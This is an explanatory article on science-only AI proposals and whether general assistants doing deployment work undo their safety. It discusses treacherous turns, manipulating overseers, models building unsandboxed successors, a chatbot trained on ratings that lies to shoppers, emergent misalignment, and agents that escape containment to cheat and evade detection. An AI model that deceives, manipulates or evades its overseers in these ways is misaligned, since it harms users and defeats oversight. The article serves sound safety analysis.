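# Whether handing deployment work to general AI assistants undoes the safety benefit of science-only AI

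## Science-only AI and the work it leaves to others

Science-only AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that learns about and works on only science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would keep it from learning about people or about itself. The proposal comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to build very capable AI systems without losing control of them. A system that knows almost nothing about people should have a hard time deceiving them, and it might still design a vaccine or a better battery. But a design changes very little until people approve it, pay for it, install it and put up with it, and persuading them depends on knowing about people.

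### Hubinger's STEM AI

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a version of the idea under the name STEM AI. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, meaning methods for inspecting what a neural network computes, to make sure that the model was not thinking about anything outside its sandbox, the closed set of problems it works on. That rules out chat logs, novels and ratings from users as training material. The aim is a powerful problem-solver without the hazards that come with modelling humans, above all the ability to trick us. (Yoshua Bengio's later Scientist AI gives up goals of its own rather than knowledge of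 people.)

Hubinger assessed the idea without advocating it, applying the same four tests to all 11 proposals. For safety, he considered whether we would like a system that pursued the training objective and whether training would produce such a system. For competitiveness, he considered whether a developer could train this way without losing its lead and whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI to do.

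STEM AI does not clearly pass the safety tests. Hubinger thought the best possible solver of STEM problems would probably acquire goals that conflict with those of humans, since some goals, such as getting more resources, help with almost any task. Limiting its reasoning to the sandbox might prevent this in practice, but he noted that such a model could still build another model that reasons about things outside the sandbox.

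Hubinger saw usefulness as perhaps one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI. Applying it to purely technical problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could lead to cures for major illnesses. But STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that cannot help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about humans and what they want. Hubinger worried that it could leave the world with technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build and no better understanding of how to control it. He suggested using the system for applications that might help with safety, such as emulating a whole brain on a computer, but was unsure that this would work.

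### How much a system models people

A human model is whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. Hubinger relied on the case against such models that Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their example of a human model is a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They also count systems that imitate human thinking or behaviour but are not directly meant to capture anyone's preferences.

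Almost every useful system would model people to some degree, so it makes more sense to ask how much a system models them than whether it does. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that mass transit is for people to ride, so it is difficult even to state the problem of designing a transit system without mentioning them. Even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about whoever set it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, took this view in a conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 and argued that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task, and less on the source of its training feedback. A physics system can learn from human graders and still know little about them, because the right answer in physics does not depend on who is grading. A system that does sales or marketing has to model its customers no matter how it is trained.

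Garrabrant argued to Shah that if the graders judge the reasoning as well as the answer, the system will learn a good deal about human beings from their judgements. Shah agreed. He guessed that grading the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, but would add something like one percent to the information a sales or marketing system already needed.

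### What each restriction costs

Some years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described two relatives of STEM AI. He used "genie" for an AI that carries out tasks and "oracle" for one that only answers questions. A behaviorist genie is a genie whose designers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. The ban covers modelling its programmers, other AI systems and, to some extent, itself. The genie could still be extremely good at working with material objects and technology, and Yudkowsky thought the ban was one of the few restrictions that might make an AI easier to build safely while leaving it able to do something very important. He also called the restriction very severe, because the genie could not help its makers work out what people value. Enforcing it might also be exhausting, since humans could not keep up if they had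 to approve every new subject before the system modelled it and a new one came up each second.

His other sketch, a dialogue about an oracle, shows more clearly how making an AI safer can limit its usefulness. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is safe only if the machine's goals stay as intended, and that a machine confined to answering can do less to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI. Alice seals it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its own hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads the answers. Alice decides not to tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot about them from its own code. She limits the answers to a few bits and controls their timing, but he still distrusts those bits if they will be used to choose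 between two policies.

In Alice's last design, the machine may only output proofs of theorems that people have picked beforehand, and the proofs must use the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier reads each proof and outputs a 1 or a 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless.

Alice protests that they could find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the machine could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob replies that his own field, the mathematics of safe AI, is almost never held up by the need for a yes or no on an already stated theorem. The hard part is thinking up the theorems, and he estimates that such a machine would have put the field ahead by a week or perhaps a month. Alice then offers to let the machine suggest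 theorems as well. That would make it useful, but it would also reopen the rich channel to human readers that she had spent the whole conversation trying to close.

### The Riemann hypothesis, settled

Bob's question can now be answered with a real case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected frequency, and it had been open for over 150 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

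A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The procedure was close to Alice's last design and did not require anyone to trust the prover or follow its reasoning. Volunteers exported the proof as inert data, so that malicious code in the source files could not run, and checked it with several independent programs. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Other tools compared the proved theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted beforehand.

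Outside mathematics, very little has changed since. Prime numbers underlie some widely used encryption, so many people asked what the proof means for security. Sophie Schmieg answers "nothing at all" in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). To make an RSA encryption key, a program needs only a rough idea of how many random numbers it must try before it finds a prime. The prime number theorem has provided that estimate since 1896. Near a large number x, about one integer in ln x is prime, so finding a 1,024-bit prime takes roughly 700 tries, or half as many if the program skips even numbers. The Riemann hypothesis makes the estimate more precise, but key generation doesn't need the extra precision.

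In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects no magical new technology from the proof and doubts that it will change many people's lives. But he compares it to knowledge of the atom before nuclear power, and two weeks is very little time to find a use for a deep result. There is still a reason to expect less from this theorem than from most, because mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", as Yates notes. Anyone willing to assume the hypothesis was true could use those results years before the proof, whereas nobody can use a new drug before it is discovered.

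The proof did change some people's expectations of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the obvious warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky worries that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected the proof around 2035. So Yudkowsky, who wrote the dialogue, does think the proof matters a great deal to the world, but because of what it reveals about the prover. Nothing so far has answered Bob's doubt about the theorem.

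Even in mathematics, an AI proof can leave work for others. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge has released no paper in ordinary language, and the written version of the proof runs to some 60,000 pages. Certifying the result took a day, but explaining it to the people who might build on it has barely started, and a proof checker can't help with that.

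The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 are mostly general models rather than science-only AI. They learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can talk to people about nearly anything. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof came from patient prompting of an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days and largely on its own. It also says that after an earlier result on the zeta function, the object at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. A science-only AI would have no basis for this kind of ordinary courtesy between colleagues.

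In 2021 Shah thought it far easier for a system to learn general reasoning from humans than to discover it through a process like evolution, though he cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that a narrow scientific system can sometimes do superb work. The record of 2026 favours his view, since the leading developers got their results without a science-only AI, but it does not show that a science-only AI of comparable strength is impossible.

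### From a result to a changed outcome

Even if someone builds a science-only AI that works, it is unclear how its results would lead to a better future. Kumar and Garrabrant raised this problem in 2019, using theorem proving and the manufacture of objects with atomic precision as examples. They argued that giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values would not obviously lead to a future that realises those values, and they left the question open. Their approach allows only humans, or systems that do not model humans, to turn a useful aim into a precise technical task, but they set no matching condition on who applies the results in the world.

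Two years later the safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised the problem more bluntly with Garrabrant and Shah. He said that an AI that cannot do things like interact with people seemed uncompetitive, and seemed unable either to take over the world or to solve the problem of aligning AI. He asked for a plausible story in which such an AI helps. Garrabrant had suggested using it to develop brain scanning, which Byrnes found helpful but not fully convincing. Garrabrant conceded that he had no good story consistent with known physics. He could describe an imaginary universe in which cracking a single code gives unlimited computing power, and this persuaded him that the idea is not hopeless in principle. Shah would have bet against it, though not with 99 percent confidence.

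Others in the discussion offered their own stories. One participant thought that whoever invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have used them to gain a strategic advantage. Shah found that hard to believe unless the inventor was already a great power, and another participant asked how taking over the world would make it safe. In most of these stories, the inventor imposes the invention on everyone else. Participants only briefly mentioned the usual way a technology spreads, in which many people separately agree to use it.

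In a hypothetical case, a science-only AI receives a problem in physics and engineering: inactivate airborne viruses and bacteria in an occupied room, cheaply, within fixed limits on radiation, ozone and noise. People chose those limits, so the problem already reflects some human preferences. The AI returns a design for a cheap air-disinfecting device. Engineers build a few hundred of them and laboratory tests show that the device works, but nobody outside the laboratories is healthier yet.

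For that, regulators have to accept that the device is safe to run above people's heads all day. The committees that write building codes have to permit it, and perhaps require it in new schools. City governments have to find the money and decide whose buildings come first. The public has to accept an unfamiliar box on the classroom ceiling, which some parents will distrust regardless of the laboratory results. All of this is deployment work, meaning the persuasion, policy drafting and coordination that get people to put a technical result into practice.

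On Shah's scale, such work ranks high, alongside sales and marketing. The science-only AI can calculate how much ozone the device gives off, but it cannot predict which worry a parent will raise at a school meeting or infer why a city's finance office has stopped answering letters. Its designers intended this limit. People could do the work themselves, as they did for earlier technologies, but it would take years and a large staff. They could also use assistants, general AI systems such as chatbots and agents that deal with people all day and model them well. An assistant could draft the submission to the regulator in one evening and start answering parents the next morning.

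## What safety the restriction is meant to provide

An assistant that answers the parents' letters can only undo safety that the restriction provided. Keeping an AI ignorant of people should help in several ways, some of which don't depend on who writes to the parents. Most of the arguments come from *Thoughts on Human Models*. Garrabrant developed another, about oversight, in the two years after that essay, and came to think it was the strongest.

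### Independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are not certain it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox on data from a made-up city, then on data from stranger made-up cities. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

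Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI system's designs more if it had not learned about people. The transit system people would want on full reflection differs slightly from the one they approve of after reading the plans, and the developers can only test for approval. If the AI has learned nothing about people's tastes, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. An AI that has learned their tastes can also produce a design that only looks good, and it will tend to do so whenever such a design is easier to find. An audit is independent if the AI has not learned to satisfy the judge or test, so the more an AI has learned about its judges, the less independent their audit is.

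Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good and that the developers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the system has no information about what the developers approve, they approve a bad design only by luck, say 10 percent of the time. The chance that an approved design is good is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the system has learned what they approve, and they approve 80 percent of its bad designs, the chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, which is barely above the 50 percent chance for a design nobody has reviewed.

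In a written reply to the essay, Shah agreed that losing independent audits adds risk, but thought it mattered far less than building the system well to begin with. The same arithmetic partly supports him. If knowledge of people raises the share of good designs from 50 to 90 percent, then 91 percent of approved designs are good, even though the audit is as compromised as before. But the audit then adds only one percentage point, so the developers are relying almost entirely on the system having been good already, and people want an audit because they are not sure of that.

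Shah also noted that a design can pass the developers' audit only if it reflects what people want, so the system must know something about them. This is less of a problem for outputs such as travel times and breakdowns, which can be measured whatever anyone thinks of the plans. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude, which models people very well, but the audit was still independent because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. So the restriction adds little safety where a mechanical test settles the matter, and more where people have to judge, for instance, whether a new rail line is worth demolishing a neighbourhood.

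Even a system that knows nothing about people can eventually produce a flawed design that its developers approve. Each time the developers reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again, they select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it a weaker pressure than a system's own search for designs that people will approve, because it acts only once per round of repairs.

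Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how far approval and real benefit can diverge. They trained small language models to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, while the customer could learn about them only by asking. In one version of the training, a simulated customer judged the advice right after the conversation, and in the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements would tell a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one when neither did.

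In the human study, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate judgements and the other trained with hindsight. Their on-the-spot ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. After they learned whether their purchases met the requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rates were 64 percent and 23 percent. For the first chatbot, on-the-spot ratings had no significant correlation with how well customers did, so customers' approval was no longer a useful check on the chatbot.

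This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's argument but also complicates it. Both chatbots started from the same language model and had the same knowledge of people, but one misled its customers and the other mostly did not, because their training rewarded different things. A model of humans lets a system satisfy its judge without doing the job, and training determines how strongly the system is pushed to do so. Removing that model is a cruder remedy than fixing the reward, but it doesn't depend on getting the reward right.

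A better-known result in the same direction has held up less well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. After a model was trained this way, human evaluators were more likely to accept its wrong answers. Their false positive rate rose by 24 percent on questions about a text and by 18 percent on programming tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this to major bugs. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model could not learn to answer those questions correctly, so it may have learned to be persuasive instead. When they corrected one of the experiments, they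 found no evidence for the original claim. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Less ability to manipulate

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than giving them true and relevant reasons. A good model of human psychology makes manipulation much easier because a system can use it to predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to its actions. Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind actions that nobody plans to audit, such as breaking into a secure computer or hiding activity from the people in charge.

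Shah accepted this argument, though he rejected most of the others in the essay. In 2021 he put it in terms of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. To succeed, the AI has to predict what they will notice and do, which a system that has never learned about people can't do.

Kumar and Garrabrant go further and claim that a system that models people accurately is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them. One commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking. Suppose a data scientist in a police department trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes the detectives will solve. A criminal might find the model useful, but nobody would refuse to build it for fear that it was close to a system for committing the perfect crime. The objection holds for a model that only outputs a probability,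 but it has less force against an agent that makes plans and acts on them.

Ignorance of people in particular may also not be enough. A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that a system that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running its sandbox, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general is already scary, though less so than thinking about people, and Shah would also have barred the system from it. This wider restriction would rule out more of what the system could do. Garrabrant did not know whether a system could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents, but said that if not, a lot of plans would be doomed.

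### Easier oversight

By 2021 Garrabrant had refined his concern about systems that model people. His main worry was now that an overseer looking inside such a system could not tell honest help from manipulation, rather than that the system might suddenly start to manipulate people. Both require predicting what a person believes and how that person will respond, so they may look almost the same from the inside, while thinking about transistors looks quite different from either.

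Ruling out all thinking about people may exclude every dangerous kind of thinking while leaving enough useful thinking. An overseer would then not have to separate good thoughts about people from bad ones. Garrabrant guessed that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that models humans was manipulating them or helping as intended.

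The tool Garrabrant had in mind resembles a method for making credit scores fairer. Developers check whether a second neural network can work out applicants' race from the last layer of the scoring network, and they train the scoring network until it can't. Overseers would do the same with information about people, but far more thoroughly. The natural measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Garrabrant considered it intractable to compute for this purpose and thought no one had yet invented the right concept.

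Shah's main counterargument is that avoiding human models rules out one of the best safety methods available, grading a system's reasoning, because the graders also teach the system about themselves. If people grade only its answers, the system has to discover how to reason through a process closer to evolution, and may end up reasoning in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted that this danger was real, but thought it was too different in kind from the danger of human models to compare the two directly. He wanted researchers to keep working on both.

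Overseers can avoid part of the conflict by inspecting the reasoning without grading it. A system learns nothing from an inspection that never affects its training, and the overseers can shut it down if they find thoughts about people. But they then lose the chance to correct its reasoning, and if they keep building replacements until one passes, the outer-loop problem returns. A replacement may pass because its knowledge of people is harder to see. Another commenter on the essay expected any hard push against human modelling to have a similar effect, reducing the modelling overall but making a larger share of what remained implicit and hard to detect.

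Shah was also more optimistic about oversight. He thought it could be good enough to keep a system from manipulating people even if the system had learned about them. If he is right, the restriction adds less safety. It matters most to someone who shares Garrabrant's pessimism about telling honest and manipulative reasoning apart.

### Milder failures

Developers might have a sound theory of safe AI and still make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst outcomes of such a mistake depend on what the system knows about people. Their toy example is a reversed sign. A system that pursues the wrong puzzles without limit could still cause a disaster by taking resources that people need to live, but a system that maximises the opposite of what people want would be trying to make them miserable.

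Shah did not find this a convincing picture of advanced AI. It assumes that developers build a general-purpose optimiser, insert a mathematical description of its goal and can never correct it. But the bug has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained to write text that people liked. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped a penalty meant to keep the model close to ordinary language, so the model learned to write fluent text that would get the lowest possible rating. Raters were told to mark sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

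OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The reward captured in detail what people dislike, and the bug made the model optimize for it.

A flipped sign can be dangerous in a science model too. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, describes a group that took a model for designing drugs and made it reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons and new ones predicted to be even more toxic. The group did this on purpose, as a warning, and never made any of the molecules. The model needed only information about toxicity, not about what people believe or want, and a science-only AI that works on medicine would have that information too. So the argument from bugs works for mathematics and much of engineering but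 fails for a good part of biology.

The air-disinfecting device is an intermediate case. If a bug reversed the limit on ozone, the science-only AI would design a device that emits high levels of ozone from a classroom ceiling. Engineers could detect the mistake with a meter before anyone installed the device.

Researchers later found a kind of failure that Kumar and Garrabrant did not foresee. Training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after such training. They found several patterns that correspond to misaligned characters, and one of these, a "toxic persona", had the most control over whether the bad behaviour spread. Training on a few hundred harmless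 examples restored the model's good behaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for where these characters come from. In four open-weight models, the bad training strengthened patterns related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single patterns by hand made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates the patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

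This suggests that a narrow fault can turn into general malice because the model has a villain to imitate. A science-only AI that had never read a story would presumably lack one, so a fault in its code-writing might not spread to its other behaviour. Neither group trained a model without human text, so nobody has tested this directly. The connection to stories is also not simple, since further training on the villain stories themselves did not reliably cause the broad misbehaviour, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

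Kumar and Garrabrant also mention a security danger that does not come from a faulty goal. If an AI accurately represents human values and cares about them, someone can threaten those values to control it. Shah replied that he would still much rather have an AI that shares our values and is vulnerable to threats than one that does not share them.

### Simulated minds and unintended agents

Two smaller benefits depend on the idea that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be somewhat like a person. If such a model could suffer, a system that ran many of them might do great harm without anyone noticing, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. Since people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might also come to contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that avoiding human models reduces this second danger only slightly. Shah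 agreed, and expected mind crime to end fairly quickly if people build AI that shares their values.

### Where the protection runs out

All of this assumes that the science-only AI stays ignorant of people. Shah thought it would be the lower-risk option while such systems are somewhat smarter than humans, but he was far more scared of it once they are much smarter than that. A system with goals will probably seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. A sufficiently intelligent system could learn about them very quickly and then carry out the treacherous turn that its ignorance had prevented. People can at least hope that a system they have overseen closely from the start has learned to try to help them. Garrabrant did not want to rely on science-only AI forever either, and he agreed that it postpones the problem, since human values have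 to enter the picture at some point.

Hubinger warned that a sandboxed model could build another model that looks outside the sandbox, which would not require such extreme intelligence. He considered this a general problem for safety guarantees, because a guarantee about one system may not hold for the systems it creates, but thought it was especially bad for this proposal. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any goal-directed search of its own, or allow such searches but make sure that each is directed only at the immediate task. Hubinger hoped that either condition would be easier to enforce if the system did not model humans, since a system that models agents is more likely to become one.

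His other objection was that a science-only AI cannot help with alignment. Hubinger pointed out that the wealth and power it creates could support much alignment research, but someone else would have to do that research. If assistants do it, people will have to trust systems that model humans, and in the area where mistakes do the most harm.

### Which benefits delegation can threaten

If a city uses a general assistant to explain a transit plan designed by a science-only AI, the science-only AI gains no knowledge of people, as long as nothing the assistant learns about them is passed back to it. But the city council now sees the plan through a system that has information about what councillors like to hear. Delegation can therefore threaten the safety benefits that depend on what surrounds the science-only AI, but not those that depend only on what is inside it.

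| Intended benefit | What it depends on | Whose property it is |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whether anything that shapes what the judges see has learned to satisfy them | Everything around the science-only AI |
| The science-only AI cannot plan a manipulation | Its own ignorance of people | The science-only AI alone |
| People can decide without manipulation by any AI | Every AI system that communicates with them | Everything around the science-only AI |
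| Overseers can notice thoughts about people | Inspection of the science-only AI's reasoning | The science-only AI alone |
| Bugs in the science-only AI do milder harm | What it knows about people, and how dangerous its subject is | The science-only AI alone |
| The science-only AI contains fewer simulated minds and unintended agents | How closely it models people | The science-only AI alone |

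## How hazards can return when separate systems are combined

The objection to pairing a science-only AI with an assistant is that the danger may lie in the whole rather than in either AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some catastrophes require both great technical power and influence over people.
2. A science-only AI may have the technical power, but its ignorance of people keeps it from having the influence.
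3. An assistant that does the deployment work has the influence.
4. So the combined system, which includes both AIs and the people who use them, has everything that those catastrophes require.

If this objection is right, the restriction makes one system safer but may leave the world about as exposed as before. But everything a catastrophe requires could be present without causing one, so the objection also needs an explanation of how the separate parts would combine.

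### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers", skills that would be especially important to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises what each is for. The list divides fairly well between a science-only AI and an assistant, though Bostrom did not have science-only AI in mind.

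| Superpower | What an AI would use it for | Which system would have the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | The science-only AI |
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Possibly the science-only AI, though its developers keep it from learning about itself |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control | Both: finding a software flaw is technical, but tricking an employee out of a password is not |
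| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Both: one can invent products and the other can sell them |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | The assistant |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, getting support and encouraging the actions it wants | The assistant |

Bostrom's takeover scenario supports the first premise. In this scenario, an AI improves itself, makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans who could oppose it. The AI has to know what people will believe in order to pretend successfully, and it needs extraordinary technology to win an open conflict with all of humanity.

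The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticises Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. His criticism fits a science-only AI well, since even a brilliant design has no effect until someone builds it. An assistant that finds people to build the design removes part of that obstacle.

The second premise is not fully secure. The guide notes that an AI with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills, which is close to Hubinger's worry about what a sandboxed model might build. If it did, the restriction would fail even without an assistant's help.

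On the third premise, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An assistant that writes good letters to parents falls far short of that. But the objection doesn't require a superpower, because people need little persuasion to adopt a technology that offers them a great deal. An assistant without superhuman skill could talk a government into adopting a weapon that none of its rivals has, but so could an ordinary human lobbyist.

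### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The objection also has a mathematical form. Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) treats an AI system as a set of capabilities, each of which can be an AI model, a piece of software or a process that involves people. Rules connect the capabilities, and each rule applies only when all of its inputs are present at once. In Spera's example, a program that books trips to Paris can work out the best price only if it has the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

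The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is the set itself plus everything the rules can produce from it. To compute it, one adds the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. The travel program starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile, and after five rounds it has all twelve in the example. Spera marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls a set safe if its closure contains none of them.

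His central theorem is that two safe sets can become unsafe when someone combines them. In mathematical language, safe sets are not closed under union. The proof is a single example with three items, which fits deployment work well:

- D is a harmful design.
- M is the ability to move people to build it.
- F is the design built at scale, which is forbidden.

The only rule is that D and M together produce F. A science-only AI that has only D can't produce anything else, so cl({D}) = {D}. The same is true of an assistant that has only M, so cl({M}) = {M}. Neither closure contains F, so each system is safe on its own. But cl({D, M}) = {D, M, F}, so the pair is unsafe.

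Suppose D is an air-disinfecting device that damages children's eyesight over several years, too slowly for the laboratory tests to detect. A few hundred prototypes can hurt only the people near them. The assistant's letters and submissions then help put the device in every classroom in the country. They would have done the same for a good device, so nobody can remove M without giving up most of the benefit.

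The example works only because the rule has two inputs. If D could produce F by itself, the science-only AI would be unsafe from the start, and the assistant would make no difference. A weapon that one person can build in a garage comes close to this case.

### What the theorem leaves open

Spera calls his counterexample intentionally minimal and does not present the mathematics as new. Logicians have long known that rules with several inputs behave this way, and security researchers have spent decades studying how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. His practical conclusion is that checking each component cannot by itself guarantee that the whole is safe. So even if a science-only AI is safe, that does not show that it is safe when combined with a general assistant.

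If F is in the closure, F can happen, but that alone doesn't show the pair is dangerous, because the theorem doesn't cover how likely F is or anyone's motives. Spera leaves a probabilistic version as an open problem. He also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6 percent contained at least one step that needed several inputs together. These were everyday software tasks, so the figure suggests that rules requiring several inputs are common, but not that they often lead to harm.

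In Spera's model, adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so adding a safety inspector to D and M would not remove F. To represent an inspector, one has to change the rule so that F requires D, M and the inspector's approval. This restores safety only if the assistant can't obtain the approval by persuasion. If a second rule lets M produce approval, D and M reach F again in two steps. An inspector who measures the device's effects on eyesight is therefore a much better safeguard than one who reads the assistant's summary of them.

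People can already supply M, since Spera's capabilities include processes that involve people. People have promoted every harmful product that sold well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful design that passes its tests, and that people working without an assistant would adopt such a design one time in five. The risk is then 1 in 5,000. An assistant that makes adoption twice as likely raises it to 1 in 2,500, but unlike in the example with only D, the risk was not zero to begin with. An assistant that noticed the first complaints about eyesight and reported them might lower the risk.

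A computer can quickly work out a closure from a complete list of rules. But nobody can write that list for designs that don't exist yet, or say in advance which of those designs belong under D.

### Who would bring the parts together

A misaligned assistant, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause harm by asking the science-only AI for a dangerous design and describing it as an ordinary engineering problem. The difference between an honest request and a malicious one often lies in the requester's intentions, which a science-only AI does not understand. This lack of understanding keeps it from deceiving people, but it would also keep it from noticing that someone was deceiving it.

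An assistant could plausibly be misaligned. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), by Yoshua Bengio, who leads the science at the safety nonprofit LawZero, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. But a misaligned assistant would gain something from a science-only AI only if that AI were better at science. General models produced most of the mathematical results of 2026, so an assistant might have both D and M on its own. In that case, the danger would be just as great without the science-only AI.

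A misaligned science-only AI would find it harder to act through an honest assistant, because it would have to predict how the assistant and its readers will react. The science-only restriction is meant to prevent such predictions. A cruder plan would need less knowledge. For instance, the AI could give every computer chip it designs a hidden feature that later gives it more computing power, and the assistant could promote the chips in good faith. The AI would still have to know that people build its designs and that engineers inspect them. It might learn this from the assistant's messages if developers let those messages reach it.

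People can misuse a science-only AI and a general assistant together even if neither is misaligned. A person can ask the science-only AI for the design and the assistant for the campaign, without telling either system how the other is being used. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own. Even without an assistant, the science-only AI's ignorance of people doesn't protect against malicious users, who bring their own knowledge of people and their own purposes. An assistant makes these users more dangerous mainly by replacing staff they would otherwise have to recruit, some of whom might have refused to help or revealed the plan.

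Harm could also come about without a misaligned system or a malicious user, if an assistant distorts what it passes on.

### Whether missing knowledge comes back

A misaligned science-only AI becomes more dangerous if it can use knowledge about people that it gets from outside. The closest evidence comes from language models kept ignorant of a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the main training documents.

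The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing material when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities did not suffer. When researchers tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material, the models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

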